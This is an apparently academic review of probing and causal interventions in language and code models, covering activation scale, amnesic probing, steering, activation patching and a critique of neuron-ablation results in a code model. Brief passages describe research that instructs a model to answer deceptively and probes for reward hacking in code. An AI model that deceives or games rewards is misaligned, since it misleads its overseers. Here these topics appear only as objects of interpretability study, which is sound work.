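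In OLMo-2 1B, accuracy on the moral sentences stayed at about 95% from training step 4,000 onward, but mean critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. Late layers also seemed much more robust than early ones, with a critical noise of 10.0 compared with 1.4 at step 36,000. Measuring fragility therefore appeared to show large changes that accuracy did not reflect.

Most of these changes came from the size of the activations. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by eight also multiplies their distance from the boundary by eight, although the classes overlap exactly as much as before. In OLMo-2, the typical size of an activation grows about eightfold from early to late layers. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations in every layer to the same size, the ratio between late and early layers fell from 7.1 to about 2. He doesn't claim that the remaining difference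 is a real difference in robustness. The decline during training disappeared, with a mean of 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000.

A comparison between differently trained models held up better. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of an early version of OLMo-2 on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on general prose. Peak probe accuracy was nearly identical (74% for the stories and 75% for the other two), but the model trained on repeated statements had the lowest critical noise. It was still lowest after he corrected for activation size (1.37, against 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two). However, the correction removed about two-thirds of the gap, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference from the story-trained model only just excluded zero (0.01 to 0.91). Accuracy was also only around 75%, so the experiment shows that models with nearly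 equal probe accuracy can differ in fragility, but not that fragility can reveal differences when accuracy is near 100%.

Measuring fragility in Qwen could show whether the classes are further apart at layer 19 than at layer 2, even if accuracy is 98% at both. Researchers would first have to put each layer's MLP outputs on a common scale. Otherwise, the fragility curve might mainly show how activation size changes with depth.

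## Use, and the interventions that test for it

A code model uses a programming concept at some place in its computation if changing only the information about the concept there changes the output in the way we would expect from the concept. For example, `for` can appear in a comment, as in `x = 42  # for`, or begin a loop. In the comment, the next token could well be an English word, but the loop needs a variable name. If the model uses this distinction at the `for` token, switching the information there from "comment" to "loop" should make variable names more likely and English words less likely. An intervention is an experiment that changes a model's activations during a run and measures the change in output.

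Decodability is a relation between activations and labels. A layer's probe accuracy would stay the same if someone deleted every layer after it.

Information can also be available to later layers without affecting them. Each later block receives the whole residual stream, but it may not use a particular direction in it. After the last attention block, the vector at an earlier position is no longer available at the last position, so it cannot influence the prediction there, however well a probe can classify it.

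To show that a model uses a concept, an intervention on its activations must also change the output more than a comparable random change would, and in the direction expected if the model uses the concept. Setting half of a layer's coordinates to zero would probably ruin the model's predictions on any text, so the damage would reveal nothing about for loops in particular.

### Properties that cannot help with the task

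Networks can encode properties that are useless for the task they learn. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One training set contained only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help to find the answer. Probes with one hidden layer, trained afterwards on sentences in both tenses, could still tell past from present.

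In a recurrent network that averages its vectors over the sentence, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% after training on a sample of the same size with mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%. The test sentences contained different verbs from the training sentences, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising verbs.

Much of this accuracy came from the pre-trained word embeddings the networks started with. With random initial embeddings, accuracy fell to 63.1% for the past-tense training set and 63.8% for the mixed one, which are still above chance and still nearly equal.

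Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task, in which a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Its presence was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors retained less of this information.

These experiments show that a probe can be highly accurate even when the property it detects is useless. They don't show how often this happens in code models, because the networks were small and weren't transformers, and because a program's grammar does help to predict its next token.

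### A copied coordinate

A small example shows why probe accuracy cannot identify what a model uses. Suppose an activation at the word "for" has two coordinates, x and y. Both are 1 in a real loop and −1 in a comment, because an earlier layer copied x into y. The rest of the model computes the probability that the next token is a variable name from x alone:

p = σ(3x)

This gives 95% in a loop and 5% in a comment. Probes with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all classify every example correctly, and the (0, 1) probe depends only on y.

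The table shows what happens when an experimenter intervenes on the activation of a comment, (−1, −1).

| Intervention | New activation | Probability of a variable name |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1) | 5% |
| Set y to zero | (−1, 0) | 5% |
| Set x to zero | (0, −1) | 50% |
| Erase the direction (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 5% |
| Erase the direction (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 50% |
| Add 2 × (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 5% |
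| Add 2 × (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 95% |
| Copy y from a loop | (−1, 1) | 5% |
| Copy both coordinates from a loop | (1, 1) | 95% |

The output depends entirely on the difference between loops and comments, through x, but someone who tests only the direction (0, 1) might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use that difference. Testing (1, 1) produces a large effect, even though half of that probe's weight is on a coordinate that doesn't affect the output. An intervention tests a particular change to the activations, and it takes further evidence to infer whether the model uses the concept.

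### Ablating neurons

Ablation sets chosen neurons to zero or to their average value while the model runs. If this changes the output much more than ablating the same number of random neurons with similar activity, the chosen neurons matter for that output.

A small effect is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Suppose the output in the example depended on both coordinates, with p = σ(3x + 3y). The probability of a variable name in a real loop would be 99.8%. Setting either coordinate to zero would lower it only to 95%, so each would look dispensable when tested alone. Setting both to zero would lower it to 50%.

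A large effect can also mislead. If a neuron is normally 4 in comments and 6 in loops, setting it to zero gives the later layers a value they have never received, and their response may have nothing to do with loops. Setting the neuron to its average, 5, removes the difference between the two cases while staying close to its normal values. But this also removes any other information carried by the neuron's variation. A coordinate of the MLP output is unlikely to respond to only one concept, so a drop in accuracy after an ablation could be due to the loss of something other than the concept being tested.

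### Erasing a probe direction

Instead of ablating whole neurons, one can remove only the component of an activation h that lies along a probe direction w:

h′ = h − (w·h)w/‖w‖²

The probe's weighted sum is then w·h′ = w·h − w·h = 0, so the probe gives every snippet the same score. For w = (1, 1) and h = (−1, −1), w·h is −2 and ‖w‖² is 2, so subtracting (−2/2) × (1, 1) from h leaves (0, 0).

Erasing one direction may leave the label decodable. In the example, a new probe can still reach 100% accuracy using x after (0, 1) is erased. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore erased directions repeatedly. They trained a linear probe, erased its directions, and trained another probe on what remained, until a probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors to the rest of the model and measured how its predictions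 changed.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, which predicts the word at each position. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted the word correctly about 94% of the time when the input contained it.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
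| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified the starts and ends of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer, but removing this information did not harm word prediction. Removing the information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 percentage points, while the random control lowered it by only about four, which is good evidence that the model uses the tags. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction. Six properties are too few to rule out a relation, but the phrase-boundary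 result alone shows that a decodable property can be unimportant at a given layer.

The row for grammatical relations shows that removing many dimensions can itself damage predictions. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and removing 738 of them at random lowers word accuracy to 12.3%. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, targeted and random removal both left an accuracy of 4.7%, so their control gives no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations in that case.

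The result for phrase boundaries also depends on whether the word is hidden and which layer is changed. With the word hidden, removing phrase-boundary information from the last layer caused drops of 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than the control did, and removing it from the middle layers did the most harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last.

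Later layers could partly restore a property that had been removed from an intermediate layer. With the word visible, removing the 12 part-of-speech tags from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points. Removing them from layers after the seventh lowered it by 17 to 46 points. A linear erasure leaves nonlinear traces of a property, and a later layer can make these linearly decodable again. In a transformer, a later layer can also get the information from other positions. A model may therefore use a property even if removing it has little effect on the output, because later layers can recover it.

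Wilam's labels have only two values, so it isn't necessary to remove hundreds of directions. Suppose one erases the direction from the average checker activation to the average concept activation. The two classes then have the same average. For a probe with zero weights and a constant equal to the logit of the concept share, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

(1/N) Σ (p − y)h

which is zero when the class averages are equal. Because the loss is convex, no logistic regression can achieve a lower loss on these activations than this constant prediction. In the example, the averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so a single step removes the information from both coordinates. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes this method and a related one, LEACE, because they should remove the target information more precisely than the iterative procedure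 does.

### The parts of a probe direction that affect the output

Parts of a probe direction may be irrelevant to the output even when erasing the whole direction changes it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separated these parts in *Decodability is Not Causality* using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates an activation as a sum of learned directions dᵢ, called features, each multiplied by a strength fᵢ. Most strengths are zero for any given input.

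Tiwari and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The probe direction separated true from false statements almost perfectly at layer 20 (an AUC of 0.98). They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features once by how closely they align with the probe direction, and once by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

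They then subtracted sets of features from the activation:

h′ = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ

Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings reversed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 reversed it for 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe reversed the answer for 6%, and removing random features did so for 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the reversals were not due to garbled output.

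The shared features still reversed more answers than the probe-only features in the robustness checks, but the gap was much smaller than in the main result (27% against 6%). Over five random samples, the shared features reversed 10.5% of answers and the probe-only features 5.9%. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%.

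Erasing the whole probe direction reversed 18.1% of answers, so the model does not ignore it. In this experiment, however, the features most closely aligned with the probe were not the ones with the largest effect on the answer. Alignment does not account for how active a feature is. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, which does account for activity, ablating them reversed 17.6% of answers.

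It is less clear that the model uses these features to represent truth. In a count of 800 statements, removing 16 shared features produced 90 reversals, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Tiwari and colleagues rightly consider this consistency a sign of a real causal effect, but removing features that simply favoured the word "True", whatever the statement, would produce the same pattern. Stronger evidence would come from an intervention that raises the probability of "True" for some statements and lowers it for others, depending on what the change implies about their truth.

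### Steering along a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is often the probe direction scaled to length one, and α sets the strength. Erasure tests whether the model needs the information along a direction. Steering tests whether moving the activation along it is enough to produce the behaviour that goes with the concept.

Later layers can undo steering as well. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence. Linear probes on the model's activations predicted these ratings accurately, but steering along the probe directions at a single layer had little effect on them. Bigelow and colleagues attribute this to later layers correcting the change. The ratings did change when they steered at seven layers at once, or at one layer along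 the difference between two class averages.

In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The definition of use requires that nothing else change, and these results show how hard that is to achieve with related concepts. The same problem could arise with `For` and `While`, which both have an indented body.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, analysed why steering so often fails. For each concept they chose a set of tokens that express it. If r is 1 for these tokens and 0 for all others, then for a small step v the total probability of the set changes by about

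σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × Corrₚ(r, Jv)

The matrix J maps a small change in the activation to the resulting change in every token's score, before the model turns scores into probabilities. The standard deviations σₚ and the correlation both weight each token by its current probability. Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment.

- Capacity is how much a step along v changes the output at all. In Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose counterpart of Wilam's model, they estimate that this sensitivity is concentrated in only about 23 directions for a given context, out of 3,584.
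- Responsiveness is how easily the concept's tokens can gain probability in the present context. If their total probability is P, it equals √(P(1 − P)), which is 0.5 for P = 0.5 but only 0.03 for P = 0.001.
- Alignment is whether the change favours the concept's tokens over others. If it is negative, steering towards a concept makes the concept less likely.

In experiments on four models, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it. Increasing the steering strength α helps only up to a point, because high values make the text less fluent.

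Steering a code model is a more informative test at positions where the next token depends on the concept. At the end of a complete snippet, the next token may well be a line break whether or not the snippet contained a loop. Steering the loop concept there could have little effect on the next token even if the model uses the concept at earlier positions or to predict later lines.

Shafran and Geva also trained what they call causal probes, which are linear probes restricted to the directions to which the output is most sensitive. In the main results, these directions form a 128-dimensional subspace. Median accuracy in detecting 50 concepts fell from 93.8% for ordinary probes to 90.4% for causal probes. The median steering score, which combines the expression of the concept with fluency, rose by 17% for Llama, 57% for Qwen and 118% for Gemma.

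A probe can lose most of the available dimensions and still classify nearly as well, while becoming far better at steering. This suggests that ordinary probe training gives considerable weight to directions with little effect on the output. The simple difference between class averages often steered about as well as causal probes, so causal probes aren't necessarily the best tool for steering.

### Swapping activations between inputs

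The fourth intervention, activation patching, copies an activation from one run into another. To test a code model, one could run it on a snippet with a real loop and on a matched snippet with a comment, copy the vector at one layer and position from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue. If the prediction moves towards that of the first run, the copied vector carries information that affects the prediction.

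Copying a vector from one code snippet to another has an advantage over zeroing or steering, because the vector comes from a real input. But swapping a whole vector transfers everything that distinguishes the two snippets at that position, including surface cues. The snippets should therefore differ as little as possible apart from the concept, like the minimal pairs that control for surface cues in probing.

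Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with linear probes in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, with one vector per patch. An additional vector, at the CLS token, supplies the final answer. They fine-tuned a 12-layer model to count between one and ten black shapes on a white grid, and it did so without error.

Huang and Chang used one image containing shape A and another containing shapes A and B. They copied the vector at A's position from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. Although A was in both images, doing this in the middle layers changed the model's answer from one to two. The reverse swap changed it from two to one.

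The probes gave a different picture:

| Vector | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| At a shape | Probe weak, swap changes the answer | Probe above 90%, swap has no effect |
| At the CLS token | Probe about 90%, swap has no effect | Swap changes the answer |

The vectors at the shapes become highly decodable only once they no longer affect the output. At the end of the network, this follows from the architecture, since no attention step remains to carry their content to the CLS token. For the CLS token itself, Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that a vector swapped in at the middle layers loses its influence because attention is still adding new information there.

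The experiment also shows a less familiar mismatch, in which a vector has a causal effect even though a probe decodes little from it. The model may use information in a form that a linear classifier cannot decode, or the vector may carry something other than the exact count, such as a partial sum. Tests with more shapes support the second explanation. In one, copying a rectangle's vector from an image with three shapes into an image with only the rectangle raised the answer from one to two, but never to three. "Weakly decodable" in this study therefore refers to the total count, and a probe for another quantity might have done better.

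Huang and Chang found the same general patterns in 20 pairs of images, all in a single small model. Their results clearly show that either measure can be high when the other is low, but not how often this happens in language models.

### Swapping along one direction

It is also possible to swap only the component along a unit direction v and leave the rest of the activation alone:

h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h)v

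Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used this to test whether how a probe is trained affects its causal results. They call a direction intervention-faithful if intervening on it changes the output as the ground truth predicts, which is close to the definition of use.

Their probes predicted a well-known person's birth year from Llama-2-7B's activation at the end of the person's name. The prompt continued with "was born in 19", so the model's next digit gave the decade. If v is the direction the model uses for birth years, then replacing the component along v for someone born in the 1920s with the component for someone born in the 1980s should move the predicted decade towards the 1980s.

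They compared ordinary least squares with ridge regression, which adds an L2 penalty on large weights. As a reference, they used distributed alignment search, which chooses a direction directly for its effect in such swaps.

| Direction | Error in predicting the birth year | Error of the decade after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, no penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 |
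| Distributed alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The errors are mean squared errors, with birth years rescaled to a variance of one. With no swap, the error is 13.7. The direction that predicted birth years most accurately had no useful effect on the output, while the ridge direction removed about half of the error.

Emneby and colleagues explain this with the weight that a probe gives to each principal component, that is, to each of the uncorrelated directions in which the activations vary:

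weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose one component has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the target, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe direction points almost entirely along the second component, which hardly varies. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights are about 0.45 and 0.01. If the model uses only the first component, swapping along the unpenalised direction will have almost no effect.

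Testing on new examples does not always reveal the problem. It did for birth years, where the least-squares probe's error on held-out people rose to 0.38, versus 0.28 for the ridge probe. But in a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, the least-squares probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's error on held-out sequences, even though its directions had almost no effect on the output.

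Emneby and colleagues tried many values of the ridge penalty λ and kept the one that worked best in interventions, so their results do not show that an arbitrary penalty would lead to a causally relevant direction. Their theory also covers only probes that predict numbers, not logistic regression.

Tiwari and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in logistic-regression probes for their true-or-false task. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% for every penalty they tried, but only about four of the 30 features with the largest weights under the strongest penalty were also in the unpenalised probe's top 30. Wilam doesn't report his penalty, so if interventions along his released probe directions had no effect, the reason could be how the probes were fitted rather than the model not using the concept.

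The opposite error is possible too. Emneby and colleagues cite earlier work by Makelov and others, who warned that an intervention can activate a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs. In the example with x and y, suppose the model computes

p = σ(3x + 6 max(0, y − x − 1))

On real inputs y equals x, so the second term is always zero and y has no influence. If an experimenter copies y from a loop into a comment, the activation becomes (−1, 1), the second term equals 6, and the probability of a variable name rises from 5% to 95%. The model then appears to use y. Emneby and colleagues reduce this risk by copying only values that occur in real activations, but that wouldn't prevent the error here, because −1 and 1 are both normal values and only their combination is new. Setting y to zero would leave the output unchanged for both loops and comments, so the two interventions would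 give conflicting results, which would reveal the error.

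## Intervention results in code models

The only intervention in Wilam's paper acts on neurons, not probe directions. He set groups of neurons in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to zero and measured how the model's predictions changed. Each group consisted of one concept's "concept-only" neurons at one layer, which are those that pass the 0.5 threshold on concept prompts but not on checkers.

### Zeroing the concept-only neurons

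Wilam ablated each set on concept prompts and on matched checker prompts, and recorded the change in the log probability of a target token. (He doesn't say which token is the target.) He then compared the two changes:

Δ = change on concept prompts − change on checker prompts

A negative Δ means that the ablation did more damage where the concept was present than where it was absent. As a control, he ablated random sets with the same number of neurons. A concept passes if its Δ is negative and lower than that of the random sets. He calls this result a double dissociation.

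| Concept | Neurons | Layer | Δ, concept-only | Δ, random | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Import` | 72 | 21 | −0.054 | −0.007 | passes |
| `Try` | 473 | 20 | −0.053 | +0.066 | passes |
| `While` | 299 | 19 | −0.051 | +0.042 | passes |
| `Assert` | 176 | 18 | −0.032 | +0.004 | passes |
| `FunctionDef` | 86 | 20 | −0.018 | −0.009 | marginal |
| `For` | 44 | 21 | −0.015 | −0.001 | marginal |
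| `Break` | 362 | 19 | −0.032 | −0.066 | fails |

The largest effect, −0.054 for `Import`, is a relative change of about 5%, because e^(−0.054) = 0.947. If nothing changed on the checkers, a target probability of 40% on the concept prompts would drop to about 38%. A small effect is unsurprising because the ablation covers only 72 of 3,584 coordinates at a single layer, and the residual stream still carries what the other layers wrote.

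The random sets are a reason for caution because their Δ ranges from −0.066 to +0.066, and no concept-only set moved that far from zero. Zeroing several hundred arbitrary neurons can evidently hurt one kind of prompt more than the other by 6 or 7%. Wilam doesn't report how many random sets he used or how much they varied, so one can't tell how often a random set of 473 neurons would reach the −0.053 measured for `Try`. The results for `Import` and `Assert` look more reliable because the random values for the smaller sets are all within 0.01 of zero.

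The design also favours the concept-only sets. Their neurons tend to be more active on concept prompts than on checkers, so zeroing them usually changes the activations on concept prompts more. For example, zeroing a neuron that averages 0.6 on concept prompts and 0.4 on checkers shifts its activation by those amounts on average. The larger shift may do more damage even if the neuron has nothing to do with grammar. Random sets of the same size don't have this bias. A stricter control would use random sets that remove as much activation from each kind of prompt as the concept-only set does.

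Choosing the layer with the largest effect also favours the concept-only set, because the table seems to give the random sets' Δ at that layer rather than at their own best layer. If the ablations had no real effect and Δ varied randomly from layer to layer with a standard deviation of 0.02, the most negative of 28 independent values would average about −0.04. In Wilam's favour, all seven peaks fall at layers 18–21, while pure noise would have scattered them. But the concept fraction also peaks around these layers, so larger sets may account for part of the pattern.

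The table does not fully support the term "double dissociation". In neuropsychology, the term refers to two lesions, one that impairs task A but not B and another that impairs B but not A. Showing the second half here would require ablating the neurons that are active only on checkers and finding more damage on the checkers. Wilam defines such a "token-only" set but gives no ablation results for it.

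`Break` is one of the six modular concepts, the group with the highest share of concept-only neurons in Qwen, and it has 362 of these neurons at layer 19. Yet removing random neurons did twice as much selective damage as removing these. Wilam suggests that `break` is a rare token whose prediction depends on general context, so removing any large set of neurons hurts it. That may be right, but he doesn't test it separately. The number of neurons that respond selectively to a concept is still a poor guide to the effect of removing them, since `Import` has a fifth as many as `Break` and the largest effect in the table.

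### The link between the neurons and the probes

To connect these neurons with the probes, Wilam correlates the similarity of two concepts' probe directions with the overlap of their concept-only sets. He measures similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and overlap by the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Across the 276 pairs of concepts, the correlation peaks at 0.645 at layer 20, where one measure accounts for about 42% of the variance of the other.

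The peak correlation probably overstates the typical strength of the link, because it is the highest of 28 values. If the true correlation were 0.5 at every layer and each estimate had a standard error of 0.07, the highest of 28 independent estimates would average about 0.64. Neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the real inflation is smaller. The text does not include a figure for a typical layer.

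The 276 pairs also provide less evidence than 276 independent pairs would, because each concept appears in 23 of them. One oddly fitted probe for `Assert`, for example, affects 23 cosines. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for r would run from 0.57 to 0.71. A crude calculation with only 24 independent observations, one per concept, suggests it could be as wide as 0.33 to 0.83.

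A permutation test would address both problems. It involves shuffling the names of the 24 concepts in one of the two similarity tables, recalculating the correlation at all 28 layers, keeping the highest, and repeating this thousands of times to get the distribution of peaks expected by chance. The test would be easy to run, since Wilam used one for clusters of Rust neurons in the same paper and the data released through piotrwilam's repository include the pairs of Jaccard and cosine values. A correlation of 0.645 would very likely remain significant.

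Even so, the correlation would show only that concepts with similar probe directions tend to have overlapping neuron sets. Both measures come from the same prompts, so a shared surface cue could produce the correlation. If `For` and `While` prompts both contain line breaks that their checkers lack, their probe directions and neuron sets will both be more alike.

A more direct check is to measure how much of a probe direction's squared length lies on the concept's own neurons. The 44 neurons for `For` make up 1.2% of the layer, so they would hold about 1.2% of the squared length of a random direction. The ablation would be useful evidence about the `For` probe if they held 30% of its squared length, but very weak evidence if they held 2%. The released probe weights and neuron lists should be enough to calculate this.

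### High accuracy without an effect

Some concepts had probe accuracies above 97%, but ablating them had no measurable effect. These concepts have fewer than about 20 concept-only neurons. Wilam doesn't list the concepts, but `If` and `Return` are probably among them, since he counts both among the weakest in Python.

His explanation is that the signal lies in many values below the threshold. The same result would also occur if the information were present but no later layer used it, if the probes were responding to quotation marks and line breaks, or if the ablation were too weak to reveal any effect.

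The last possibility is almost certainly part of the answer. At the damage per neuron seen for `Import`, 15 neurons would give a Δ of −0.011, and at the rate for `For`, −0.005. These are changes of 1% and 0.5%, while random sets of neurons moved Δ by up to 0.066, so no detectable effect was to be expected whether or not the model uses the concept.

Removing 15 of 3,584 coordinates is also unlikely to have removed the information. One can test this by running the probe on the ablated activations. If it is still 97% accurate, the ablation did not remove what the probe detects. Tiwari and colleagues had a similar problem with a probe for reward hacking in code. When they removed the autoencoder features most aligned with the probe, about a third of its predictions flipped on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, but almost none flipped on the original activations. The features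 accounted for little of the signal that the probe used. They conclude that researchers should check for this before interpreting such an intervention causally.

Two experiments that Wilam didn't run could distinguish between the other three explanations. One is to erase the difference between the class averages from all 3,584 coordinates, and the other is to test the probe on minimal pairs with the same tokens in a different order.

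| Explanation | Erasing the difference from the whole layer | Probe on minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Many small values that the model uses | Predictions change as the concept implies | Stays accurate |
| Information that the model doesn't use | No more effect than erasing a random direction | Stays accurate |
| Surface cues | Any change follows the cue, not the concept | Falls towards 50% |

Without these results, the alternatives explain the high accuracy and the missing effect at least as well as Wilam's account does. More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, a probe may combine a real grammatical signal with a cue from the hash signs.

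### How the choice of components affects the result

Other ablation studies of code models support some caution about neurons selected by their activity. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) tried a standard method for finding neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that are active mainly on one of five programming languages. They then zeroed each language's neurons and counted the problems for which at least one of three generated programs passed its tests. Without ablation, the model solved 49.4% of the Java problems, 46.3% of the Python problems and 40.9% of the JavaScript problems. Zeroing the "Java" neurons raised the Java score to 51.5% and the JavaScript score to 49.5%. Zeroing the "Python" neurons lowered the Python score to 42.8%, but it lowered the JavaScript score much more, to 26.0%.

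Yin and colleagues therefore proposed a score that multiplies a neuron's activity by the gradient of the loss, which measures how strongly a small change in the neuron would affect the prediction. Wilam selects neurons by activity alone. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that neurons specific to a programming language can't be identified when that language closely resembles several others. The same could be true of related constructs within Python, such as `For` and `While`.

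The number of components patched also matters. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) asked whether a small part of a model controls its preference for writing Python over another language. Their prompts end where the next token has to open a function, such as `def` in Python or `fn` in Rust. The score is the total probability of tokens typical of the other language minus that of tokens typical of Python. They ranked attention heads and MLP blocks by the effect of ablating them, kept the top 12 or the top 40, and copied their activations from a run on, say, Rust into a run on Python. They then reduced each group to a smaller circuit, compared that circuit with 30 random sets of the same size, and corrected for the number of tests.

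With 12 candidates, only one of 15 combinations of model and language had a circuit that beat the random sets and shifted the score towards the other language. With 40 candidates, six combinations did. For PHP in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the shift rose from −0.011 to +1.25. The score runs from −1 to 1, so the larger shift was enough to turn a strong preference for Python into a preference for PHP. Kumar and colleagues had concluded from an earlier version of the study, which used 12 candidates, that the preference could hardly be localised anywhere.

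The choice of prompts mattered even more. On natural programs from an existing collection, the score gap between the two languages was about 0.01, compared with 1.6 on the constructed prompts. No intervention had any effect on the natural programs. At an arbitrary point in a real program, the next token rarely reveals the language. Wilam's ablations used one threshold and his own generated prompts, so his seven verdicts might well change with a threshold of 0.4 or with longer code.

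### Program states and variable values

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, asked whether a model trained only on text represents what a program does when it runs, as well as grammatical features such as for loops. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 programs in Karel, a teaching language in which instructions move a robot around a grid. Five pairs of grids preceded each program, showing the world before and after the run but not the states in between. The trained model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

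Probes then used the model's hidden states to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2% for the linear probe and 82.3% for a probe with two nonlinear layers.

These scores might only show that the probe had learned to run programs. If the hidden states contained a list of the instructions so far, a good enough probe could work out the robot's position by itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the instructions new meanings, recalculated the robot's states, and trained new probes on the same hidden states. In the "flip" version, left and right turns change places. In the "adversarial" version, every instruction gets a different meaning, so that `turnRight` moves the robot forward and `move` turns it left. For a robot that starts out facing north, the program `turnRight, move` then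 leads to three different results:

| Meaning | Final direction | Final position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | east | one step east |
| Flip | west | one step west |
| Adversarial | west | one step north |

A bare list of instructions should serve all three sets of meanings about equally well, but the probes did best with the original one:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
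| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One nonlinear layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two nonlinear layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

This is a better control than random labels because the new labels still follow from the program, but it has weaknesses. Under the adversarial meanings, four of the five instructions turn the robot, compared with two originally, so its direction changes more often and may be harder to predict from any record. The flip version mostly avoids this problem, but the strongest probe lost only 1.7 points in that version. The model's input also contains the final grids under the original meanings, and hidden states that merely retained these grids would also make the original labels easier to predict.

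Jin and Rinard call the method a semantic probing intervention, but it changes the labels and leaves the model's activations unchanged. It can therefore help separate what the model represents from what the probe computes, but it can't show that the model uses the robot's state to choose the next instruction. Their evidence that the model does so is indirect. In the second half of training, the linear probe's score rose almost in step with the share of correct programs (R² = 0.90), although two abilities can improve together without one depending on the other.

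Later work did intervene on the activations, for a simpler aspect of meaning. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer to find the value of a variable in 17-line programs, which it did with over 99.9% accuracy. A shortened program might be:

```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The correct next token is 8. The activation patching experiment replaced one vector at a time with the corresponding vector from a run on the same program with a different number in the first line, such as 3. If the model then answers 3, that vector carries the value that the answer depends on. This test comes very close to the definition of use because the two programs differ only in that number and the expected answer is known in advance.

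In most cases, the value followed the chain of assignments, from the 8 to the `b` in the second line, then to the `q` in the third, then to the query. Wu and colleagues also identified attention heads that move the value from step to step. But when the number was in the first line and at least one more assignment lay between it and the query, the value could move directly to the colon in an early layer. This was left over from a shortcut the model had learned earlier in training, when it often output the number in the first line and was right 56% of the time. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to use variable values as a program's meaning requires, but the transformer tested had 37.8 million parameters and was trained only on these programs, so the result doesn't show that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B does the same.

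### Steering type predictions

In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2024) provide some of the best causal evidence for models trained on real code. They had two StarCoderBase models, with one and seven billion parameters, fill in missing type annotations in Python and TypeScript files from GitHub. They started with files where the model predicted the right type, then renamed variables or types, or removed other annotations, until the prediction was wrong. These edits don't change the correct type, except for its name when that was edited.

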